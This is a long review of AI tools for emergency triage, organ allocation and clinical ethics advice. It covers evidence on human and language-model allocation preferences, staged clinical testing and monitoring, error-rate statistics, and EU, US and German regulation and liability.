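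A more flexible model could learn such rules from enough choices, but it is harder to see how any model could learn people's reasons from choices alone. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected drinking to damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so a model would learn the same weight from each. If doctors showed that past drinkers do just as well after a transplant, presumably only the first group would want the weight removed.

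Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. An online survey would have recorded only the choice, not the change of mind. Interviews are slow, but even a few alongside a survey would help researchers interpret the survey's weights.

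### Kidney choices by language models

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on these choices, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models. For the eight patients from the kidney exchange study, every model's ranking had the same top two and bottom two as people's, but the rankings differed in the middle. People ranked a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker above a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, while GPT-4o ranked them the other way round. DeepSeek-R1 ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old.

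These rankings were not very robust. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking above age when the conversation included their earlier answers, but reversed the order when each question was asked separately. A hospital that asked about each patient in a separate conversation could therefore get different priorities from one that worked through a list in a single conversation.

People often prefer not to choose between patients. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 62 people made 15 choices each between patients who needed a kidney, with the extra option to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. A second group of 60 had to pick a patient, and chose the less popular one 16.6% of the time. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these results imply that undecided people who have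 to choose split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient. Many people who would flip a coin therefore lean slightly towards one patient, and a survey without that option records this as a firm preference.

The models almost never chose to flip a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, though much less often than people, and several models never did. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

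Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier finding that models are decisive. It tested 12 models on cases in which two patients needed the same kidney, and one had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly while the other had not. Models and people rated the first patient about equally responsible for the behaviour (averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose to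 allocate it at random, and their stated reason was that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. The earlier study listed drinks per day as one fact among several. The newer one told the models that the first patient received the kidney because of the second patient's "negative attribute", and asked whether this was fair. Choosing at random in that setting looks more like a firm view that blame shouldn't count than like hesitation. Longer reasoning made the models more willing to hold the patient responsible but, if anything, also more likely to choose random allocation. Many ethicists would agree with the models, so a model that differs from the public isn't necessarily at fault.

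### Attitudes among doctors, ethicists, patients and the public

Views on such software depend partly on what it would do. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports on a questionnaire about preference predictors sent to 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The doctors were generally hesitant. They worried about losing individuality and humanity, about results nobody could explain, and about whether AI could grasp an entire ethical deliberation.

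The doctors viewed human ethics services more favorably. About 82% had access to one, and 92% of those without access wanted it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of the doctors could call on an ethics service but almost none can have used a preference predictor. Their hesitation about predictors also contrasts with the views of the surrogates mentioned earlier, 21 out of 26 of whom supported the idea. Surrogates have to live with the decision, which may make them more willing to accept help, but a sample of 26 can't establish that.

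Ethicists have had few chances to form views from experience. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, reports that Benjamin Collins and colleagues at Vanderbilt looked for documented ethics consultations involving AI and found none. They had to invent cases, such as one in which a doctor disagrees with a program's warning that a patient is at high risk of suicide. Kusterbeck also describes interviews with 45 palliative care providers at four academic medical centres. The providers regarded AI predictions of death as a kind of screening, which should be based on evidence and be worth the time it takes from other work.

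The researchers also asked the 20 people interviewed about kidneys whether AI could help medical professionals with allocation decisions, a much milder question than whether it should make them. Thirteen thought it could be useful and 17 urged caution, mostly wanting a human to make or oversee the final decision. One liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer and not feeling guilty. Another thought a loss of empathy would be the scariest outcome. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of Americans, the share of all Americans who think AI could be useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

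More evidence exists on what different groups want from the rules themselves. Krütli and colleagues, cited in the interview paper by Keswani and colleagues, asked ethicists, health professionals and lay people to judge policies for allocating organs and found significant differences between the three groups. Surveys of kidney patients and transplant recipients in the UK and Australia found that they cared about medical matching and age but disagreed about how to balance benefit against equal access. The weights given to such criteria therefore depend partly on who is asked.

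### Who should settle the weights

The best argument for following public preference is that much of the disagreement isn't medical. Freedman and colleagues write that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. The public also supplies the organs and the patients, and a committee of surgeons has no obvious right to decide that question for everyone else. Kidney specialists may agree, since in another study cited in the interview paper they prioritized health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

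But public preferences can rest on mistakes. Participants in the kidney exchange study spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or about 15 seconds per pair, and were not told how long people with skin cancer in remission usually live. They still counted skin cancer in remission heavily against a patient. If they did so because they expected an early death, and most such patients live for decades, they made a factual error that an oncologist could easily correct.

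This is the main reason to rely on professional consensus, and it is a good reason for predictions. It is a weaker reason for values, because professionals often disagree about them, as the VALUEPRISM physicians did. Even professionals who agree may share a blind spot, as Dax Cowart's doctors did.

Supporters of fair procedure want an accountable body, rather than either group's preferences, to settle the matter. It would hear the evidence, publish its reasons, and allow appeals and revisions. Their most persuasive point is that a patient without children who is passed over for a parent is unlikely to be satisfied by hearing that most survey respondents preferred parents. Some interviewees thought this preference unfair to people without children, but they would be outnumbered in a vote. Boerstler and colleagues cite a related objection from Rogowski and John that common ways of combining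 individual preferences may not produce fair or socially valuable results.

Committees have weaknesses too. They can be slow. It took two decades, for example, to adjust the MELD liver formula for women. A fair hearing also doesn't produce a number by itself, so the committee still needs to know what people value and what will happen to patients under each rule. Even so, a committee seems the best of the three to have the final say, because it can use surveys and expert advice as evidence and reject a popular weight that it can't justify to the patients who would lose by it.

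The kidney exchange study contains a good example of what such a body would need to consider. Nearly all of the gains and losses from the new priorities fell on pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, because there were too few suitable swaps for them. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type lost very little, while one with type O lost a good deal. The survey didn't mention blood type, so none of the 289 participants could consider whether this was acceptable.

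## What must be tested before such a system guides care

Software can fail in a hospital even when the hospital's committee has chosen defensible weights for it. New drugs go through small safety trials before large trials of benefit, and *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar order for clinical AI. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers checked 1,357 AI devices of all kinds authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for just three devices.

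The table shows the full path for a triage tool or an ethics adviser. A reporting standard is a checklist of what researchers should publish about a study.

| Step | Problems it can reveal | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospital's own past records | The tool does badly on local patients | TRIPOD+AI, or TRIPOD-LLM for language models |
| External validation elsewhere | Accuracy depends on the habits of one hospital | The same |
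| Silent trial | Data arrive late, or there would be too many alerts | None written for it yet |
| Limited live use, with review of every case | Staff misread the output, ignore it or trust it too much | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised or stepped rollout | Patients do no better | CONSORT-AI |
| Continued monitoring | The tool gets worse as patients, staff or software change | None of these four |

### Past records

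A hospital can run a tool on its past records without affecting anyone's care, but the results will look too good if the tool gets information that a nurse would not have had yet. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, showed six language models conversations between a triage nurse and a patient one piece at a time and asked for an urgency level at five points. They scored agreement with a form of kappa in which a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. All six models had done better on completed records. Language models wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so the exact scores may not carry over to real patients, but the gap is too large to ignore in a tool meant to work while the nurse is asking questions.

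Test cases also lose their value once developers have looked at them. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* set aside 30% of its patients for a final test, but they had already been examined in an earlier analysis, so the paper does not call them an independent check. The same problem arises whenever a team rewrites a prompt or moves a cutoff after seeing the results.

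Tests also need a fair standard of comparison. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluated tools that question patients before they reach the emergency department, and compared the tools' ratings with the levels nurses later recorded. The nurses could see the patients and had their vital signs, so a disagreement did not necessarily mean the tool was wrong. In *Combining a Modified Emergency Severity Index Score with Chief Complaints*, nurses first rated each patient without vital signs, then immediately carried out a standard assessment that included them, so the comparison was fair and the patient still got proper triage.

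Sometimes the available records limit what a test can show. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, compared three kinds of AI on seven months of triage in Lille, but could use only 657 of 73,236 visits. Few of those patients were highly urgent. The test therefore provides little evidence about the other 99% of visits, or about errors in highly urgent cases, which matter most.

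Results from other hospitals show how much a tool's accuracy varies from place to place. The Epic sepsis model is the standard example of the risk of relying on the developer's figures. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) states that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A hospital can know only that a model worked on certain patients at a certain time. For a hospital buying a tool built elsewhere, a test on its own records is an external validation, and probably the most relevant one.

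### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a fixed version of the tool runs on live patients where it would be used, but staff cannot see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, points out that they can reveal failures that tests on old records can miss. For example, the records may contain an oxygen level for every patient, although nurses usually enter it ten minutes after triage. A silent trial would expose this delay. It also lets a hospital count the alerts staff would have received.

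Researchers don't yet agree on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified. Most reported the AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what was actually wrong with the patient. The research team is now developing guidance and would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

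Even a well-run trial depends on a trustworthy outcome measure. *The silent trial* describes a tool for detecting obstructed kidneys, whose developers counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon had operated on it. The decision to operate partly reflects the surgeon's judgment and the patient's wishes. Hospital admission is also an imperfect outcome measure for triage, since a doctor may admit someone mainly because they live alone.

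Some recent studies of emergency triage come close to a silent trial. The Mount Sinai comparison described earlier, *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, collected nurses' predictions as patients arrived. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses on children arriving at an Istanbul hospital, with paediatric specialists' ratings as the standard. The clearest recent example of a silent trial comes from radiology. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team hid a tool's output from radiologists, then used the results to choose the tool's settings and write its safety case.

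No silent trial of an AI ethics adviser appears to have been published. One possible model is *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), in which five nurses and five junior doctors at a clinic in Singapore made their own decisions before putting the question to a chatbot. An ethics consultant could write down an assessment before seeing the program's. This isn't fully silent, because seeing the program's answer in one case may influence the consultant's decisions in later ones. A stricter version would give the program only what was in the original request, hide its answer until the case had closed, and then ask outside raters to compare the two assessments without knowing which was the program's.

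### The first live patients

The next stage is to let a few staff use the tool while somebody reviews every case, preferably the same day. The reviewer needs to know what the staff member would have done without the tool, what the tool advised, and what happened. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that high agreement between staff and a model may reflect appropriate trust or too much trust. Cases where the tool was wrong help to distinguish the two. If nurses accept 95% of its good suggestions and 90% of its bad ones, they provide very little protection against its errors.

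A hospital that is satisfied with the review can then test whether patients benefit. The usual way is to randomise whole wards or hospitals, which *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls the gold standard for testing decision support. Randomising individual patients works less well, because a nurse who has learned something from the tool will also apply that knowledge to patients in the control group.

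In a stepped rollout, every site eventually gets the tool, but in random order. Suppose six emergency departments start using it two months apart. In the fifth month, three have the tool and three don't, so a bad flu season affects both groups. This would remove much of the doubt that before-and-after studies leave, though with only six departments, one unusual site could still distort the result.

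Tests of an AI ethics adviser should measure different outcomes from tests of a triage system. Researchers could ask patients, relatives and nurses whether anyone had listened to them, and count how many disputes were still unresolved after a week. They should also count requests to the human ethics service. A drop in requests might mean that staff were resolving problems earlier, or that they were avoiding the ethicist.

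### Why a reporting standard is not a pass mark

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies that build or test a prediction model, has 27 main items. Researchers must define the outcome and explain why they chose it, describe how they handled missing data, say how they identified any cutoffs, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models and has 19 main items, 14 of which apply to every type of study.

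DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers early live use. Its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general items emphasise safety and how people work with the system. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains that a trial report should state which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how they handled poor or missing inputs, and how the output contributed to decisions. The report should also analyse the system's errors or justify not doing so.

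None of these checklists sets a minimum level of accuracy, so a study could report every item and still show that the tool is useless. Collins and colleagues state that theirs "is not a quality appraisal tool" and direct readers to a separate one, PROBAST, for judging the risk of bias. Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit of ethics advice, for example, followed the applicable TRIPOD-LLM items and is a model of openness, but its cases were still only about 18 words long.

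*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements, but researchers often left out some items, including the algorithm's version. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial.

### Measures for triage and allocation tools

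Ashour and El-Banna conclude from their review that a high AUC doesn't establish that a tool beats conventional triage at the cutoffs clinicians would use. Testers can compare the two at those cutoffs using net benefit, which is the number of critically ill patients caught minus a penalty for false alarms. If a department considers ten false alarms as bad as one miss, each false alarm subtracts a tenth of a point.

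At a cutoff of 5%, that number is 19. The invented department from the section on emergency tools had 10,000 visits, and at this cutoff its model caught 255 critically ill patients with 1,230 false alarms:

255 − 1,230 / 19 = 190

Suppose the nurses currently catch 225 with 1,900 false alarms:

225 − 1,900 / 19 = 125

The model's advantage when used on its own is worth as much as catching 65 more critically ill patients with no extra false alarms. The result for nurses using the model matters more, and it could be higher or lower than the result for either alone.

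Checking calibration separately for each group may take more patients than hospitals expect. If a tool gives each of 200 patients in one group a 10% risk of death, it predicts 20 deaths. Even if that risk is correct, chance could bring the actual number to between about 12 and 28. A true risk of 13% would lead to about 26 deaths and could easily go unnoticed, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small group isn't evidence that the tool is fair to that group.

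An allocation formula can't go through ordinary limited live use, because giving an organ to one patient denies it to another. But an allocation body can run a new formula alongside the old one, without changing any actual offers, and record who would have received each offer. A few months of parallel running might well have exposed the blood type error in the US lung score before any type O patient missed out on a lung because of it.

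### Tests for ethics advisers

The missing answer key rules out a single accuracy score for an ethics adviser, but a hospital can still test a good deal.

The easiest test is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) put four cases with no single correct answer to six models in five separate sessions each. In Mitsuyama's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer over three runs, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on nine of 60 cases. Llama also disagreed most with the other models. Stability is not the same as good judgment, since a program that always said no would be perfectly stable. The hospital should therefore also check that the advice stays the same when each case is reworded without changing its substance, and that it changes when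 a decisive fact is changed.

The hospital can test for the influence of irrelevant traits, such as race or insurance, with the same counterfactual test used for triage models. Mitsuyama and colleagues recommend choosing the matched pairs of cases in advance. People have to decide which traits are irrelevant, and the answer depends on the case. For example, religion should not affect whether a patient gets pain relief, but it may explain why she refuses a transfusion.

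To test whether the advice covers the reasonable positions, a panel could list them before seeing any output, and the hospital could count how many the program mentions. The panel should include patients, relatives and nurses as well as doctors and ethicists. Raters should also judge whether a reader would realise that the panel was divided, because the models in the VALUEPRISM study discussed both sides and then nearly always recommended the same one.

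Many questions about law and hospital policy have correct answers, so a system can be tested on them. A hospital's lawyers could write questions about who may decide for a patient without relatives, or when a minor can consent, and mark the system's answers. The questions have to be local, because an answer that is correct in one state may be wrong in another. Some should cover rules that have recently changed, since a model may have learned the old ones.

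Tests should also check whether the program detects when it lacks the information needed to give advice. Testers can delete the sentence about the patient's capacity to decide from a complete case, then see whether the program asks about capacity or refers the user to a human. They should also count unnecessary referrals, such as GPT-4's frequent early advice to consult a doctor. Reducing missed gaps can increase unnecessary referrals, much as reducing under-triage can increase over-triage.

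Testers have to repeat these tests after every model update, because a new version may give different advice, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in the VALUEPRISM study. Hospitals should ask suppliers for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. They should also keep some test cases private so that nobody can tune a model to them.

### What 60 cases without an error can show

Suppose an ethics adviser gets through 60 test cases without a serious error, such as advising staff to override a competent refusal. That sounds reassuring. But a program that makes such an error in one case out of 50 would have a 30% chance of doing the same:

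0.98^60 = 0.30

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. For 60 cases, that means solving

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 0.049, or about 5%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases. Three divided by 60 is 5%, three divided by 300 is 1%, and it takes about 3,000 cases without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If one serious error turns up among the 60, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

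Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 68 serious errors a year across all US ethics consultations.

The shortcut assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the program will face. Mitsuyama's 897 answers are evidence about only 60 situations, because running a case three times still tests one situation. The limit also applies only to all the cases taken together. If 2% of the 3,000 cases involve teenagers refusing treatment, that group has only 60 cases, and its limit is back to 5%.

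No hospital can collect 3,000 real consultations alone. The median US ethics service, with three cases a year, would need a thousand years, and the median large hospital, with 32, would need more than ninety. All US hospitals together handle that many in about 16 days. Ethics services would therefore have to pool their cases, while protecting patients' details, or accept relying mostly on written cases.

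Emergency departments have far more patients, but the errors that matter most involve a small share of them. If 3% of arrivals are critically ill, testing a tool on 3,000 critically ill patients takes 100,000 visits. Mount Sinai's six departments, which see about 500,000 patients a year, could do this in ten or eleven weeks, while a small rural department might need a decade.

### Monitoring, and when to switch the system off

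A tool that passed every test can still get worse when a new disease arrives, a laboratory changes its equipment or nurses start recording symptoms differently. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Xu, 2026) recommends periodic audits and a log of what a model produced and how clinicians changed it. The article offers an argument but no data, though it's hard to see how a hospital could investigate a mistake without such a log.

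Monitoring is difficult because a useful tool changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Nurses act on the warning, and only 20 deteriorate. The tool then appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the developer retrains it on these records, it will give similar patients a lower risk, and nurses may leave them in the waiting room. Departments that haven't yet received the tool can provide a fairer comparison, which is another advantage of a stepped rollout.

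A hospital also has to decide how often to retrain its model. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated ten schedules, from weekly to never, by running a model through old records in chronological order. Other hospitals could try this before committing to a schedule. Each retrained model is a new version that needs testing, so a hospital that retrains more often also has to test more often.

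The hospital should write its rule for switching the tool off before the tool goes live, when nobody has a reputation or a contract to protect. In a department with 25 critically ill patients a month, a tool that normally misses 15% of them would miss about four. One possible rule is to suspend the tool after any month with eight or more misses. If the miss rate stayed at 15%, this would happen by chance in about 2.5% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the miss rate doubled to 30%, the rule would have a 49% chance of catching the change in the first month and an 87% chance within three. A stricter limit would catch the problem sooner but lead to more false suspensions, so the department has to choose between these risks, as it did when it set the tool's own cutoff.

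Some events should lead to suspension the first time they happen. These include a broken data feed, an unannounced version change and, for a system that gives ethics advice, a recommendation to treat a competent patient by force. The rule should name a person on every shift who can turn the system off without asking the supplier or the finance department.

There is little evidence on whether hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them. Switching a tool off is safe only if staff can manage without it. A department that has used software for three years may have nurses who have never triaged without it, so it should schedule regular shifts without the tool and compare the results.

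## Law, liability and oversight

Much of this testing is still voluntary. The European Union has written binding rules for triage software but postponed them, and in the United States the requirements depend largely on whether a program counts as a medical device.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers software for classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients. Read literally, the point covers software that sets priorities for "dispatching" triage systems, not for triaging patients. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as an example, so it is clear enough that the point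 is meant to cover patient triage.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable training data, test its accuracy and document how it works. The system must keep logs, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it. A hospital that uses the system must monitor its performance, keep the logs for at least six months, and put trained people with the necessary authority in charge of overseeing it. Public authorities must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

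These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install a triage tool in 2027, make no significant design changes, and remain exempt from these duties indefinitely. This is a poor incentive, because a triage tool can get worse as patients and record-keeping change.

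### Where triage tools and ethics advisers fall

The date that applies to a triage tool depends on whether the tool is a medical device. The Commission's emergency department example covers only software that works "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnosis. Few useful triage tools seem to fit this description. A tool that estimates the risk of death from a patient's vital signs would almost certainly be a device in Europe, so the duties that apply to it would start in 2028.

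Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of Annex III. The European Commission would exempt software that only shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures, because it doesn't rank anyone. Software that estimates healing times for managing hospital beds also falls outside point 5(d).

Software that allocates intensive care beds by predicted survival would probably be a device too. In a public hospital it might also fall under point 5(a), which covers eligibility for essential public services. The European Commission's example is software that determines who is eligible for preventive screening, and an intensive care bed is at least as essential as that. A SOFA plan that only adds up points by rules people wrote is probably not an AI system under the Act.

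Annex III is an exhaustive list and does not include ethics advice. A regulator could still treat METHAD as a medical device because it recommends for or against a treatment. A program that only lists considerations would probably fall outside both sets of rules. A preference predictor is a doubtful case because it estimates a patient's wishes rather than the course of a disease. Software that advises on withdrawing life support could therefore face lighter regulation than software that distinguishes sprained wrists from broken ones.

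A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a triage tool may take on the developer's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original developer must then supply documentation and explain known failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably specify this, which would leave the hospital with duties it can hardly fulfil.

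None of these classifications is settled. The Commission published its draft in May 2026 and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### When the FDA treats advice as a device

A US law of 2016 took some decision support software out of the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

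1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Emergency triage tools mostly fail the fourth criterion. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The guidance sets no time limit, but its examples give some idea of what counts as urgent. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for use in planning. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital, so that staff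 can step up care at once, is a device, as is software that raises an alarm for sepsis or advises whether to transfer a stroke patient. The examples do not include a program that suggests an emergency severity level, but the FDA is unlikely to consider that less urgent.

An AI ethics adviser has a better chance of avoiding the FDA's device rules. The FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against, for example, software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based partly on the patient's preferences, for a professional to revise and finalise. An adviser used in a dispute that has lasted three weeks looks similar, provided that staff can see the basis for its advice. A language model could have serious difficulty meeting that condition, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In another example, the FDA classes a program that suggests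 follow-up after a mammogram as a device, partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced the recommendation.

Whether software counts as a device under the guidance also depends on who uses it. Software that makes treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. A preference predictor might therefore need authorisation when a patient's daughter uses it but not when the patient's doctor does.

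The FDA has no specific rules for generative AI yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year. Even when software counts as a device, authorisation offers only modest assurance, because few authorised AI devices have been tested in a registered prospective trial.

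### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 rule, *45 CFR 92.210*, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the effective date.

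Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, so a printed SOFA chart should also count.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out provisions on gender identity from the wider 2024 regulation (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*), but a press release from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirms that the rest stands.

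KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a second change in 2026 that may matter more. A final rule ends HHS's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a policy disadvantages a group in practice, regardless of intent. SOFA, for example, seems to overstate Black patients' risk of death, partly through creatinine, but does not use race as an input. A hospital could therefore read the duty to search for risky inputs as not covering SOFA's effect by race, and a complaint to HHS about that effect would now be much harder to win. A kidney estimate with an explicit race multiplier would still be an obvious target.

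The table sets out the most likely position of each kind of system. Regulators and courts have not ruled on most of these cases.

| System | EU AI Act | FDA device rules | Section 1557 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software | High-risk, usually as a medical device | Probably a device | Covered |
| Software that ranks patients for intensive care | Probably high-risk as a device, perhaps also under point 5(a) | Probably a device | Covered |
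| SOFA chart on paper | Not an AI system | Not software | Covered |
| Ethics adviser for staff | Not listed in Annex III, possibly a device | Possibly exempt if staff have time and can review its basis | Covered if it informs care |
| Preference predictor for relatives | Not listed in Annex III, possibly a device | Possibly a device | Covered if the hospital uses it in care |

### Disability complaints and the German rulings

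Disability law has changed triage rules more than any law about AI has. In March 2020, disability groups began filing complaints with the HHS Office for Civil Rights about state plans for rationing ventilators. Alabama's 2010 plan had allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. Alabama withdrew the plan in April 2020. Pennsylvania removed a list of conditions that lowered a patient's priority, and Tennessee and Utah revised their plans later that year.

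The Tennessee and Utah agreements also dealt with the scores themselves. SOFA's points for the nervous system come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert person whose lifelong disability prevents them from forming words gets only 1 or 2 of those 5. Their total of 11 or 12 adds 2 points to their SOFA score. In Pennsylvania's bands, this would raise a patient's score from 4 to 6 and move them out of the first band because of a condition that may not affect their chance of surviving. The revised plans allow for adjustments in such cases. A program that reads the coma score straight from the record would make the same mistake unless someone had entered the disability as well.

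All of these cases ended in agreements, so no court decided how far a plan may count long-term life expectancy, or how much a score must allow for disability.

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued the first of its two rulings on triage, in a case brought by nine people with disabilities and chronic illnesses who feared that doctors would give them low priority in a shortage. The court accepted that doctors may consider a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. But it was concerned that they might wrongly treat a disability as a sign of a poor prognosis, and held that parliament had breached the constitution by doing nothing to prevent this.

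Parliament responded in 2022 with a law for shortages caused by an infectious disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Age and frailty could not count, and other illnesses could count only if they considerably reduced that chance. The extra points that the Massachusetts plan adds for a life expectancy under five years would have been illegal. Two experienced specialists had to assess the patients independently and agree, and a third settled any disagreement. If a patient had a disability, someone with relevant expertise had to give an opinion.

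The law also banned taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. This protects patients who already have a ventilator, but probably lowers overall survival considerably. In simulations by Li and colleagues, allowing daily reallocation increased survival more than using a better algorithm did.

Emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the law, and in a decision published in November 2025 the court struck down its triage rules. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, because its authority over infectious disease covers fighting an epidemic but not allocating treatment during one. The duty to protect disabled people remains, but it now falls mainly to the 16 states. A developer selling allocation software in Germany might therefore have to build in different rules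 for different states.

### Who answers for one wrong recommendation

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with nausea and an aching jaw. The triage tool suggests level 4, the nurse accepts it within seconds, and three hours later the woman has a cardiac arrest in the waiting room. The developer's training data included few women who had heart attacks without chest pain. The hospital had raised the tool's cutoff from 5% to 10% to reduce false alarms, and the nurse was covering two desks that night.

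The developer may be liable for a defective product. A new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that go on sale after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. US courts disagree about whether software is a product, so a US patient may have to prove negligence.

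The hospital chose the tool, moved the cutoff and decided how many nurses to put on the shift. It could be liable for any of these decisions if they were careless, and it is usually also responsible for its employees' mistakes.

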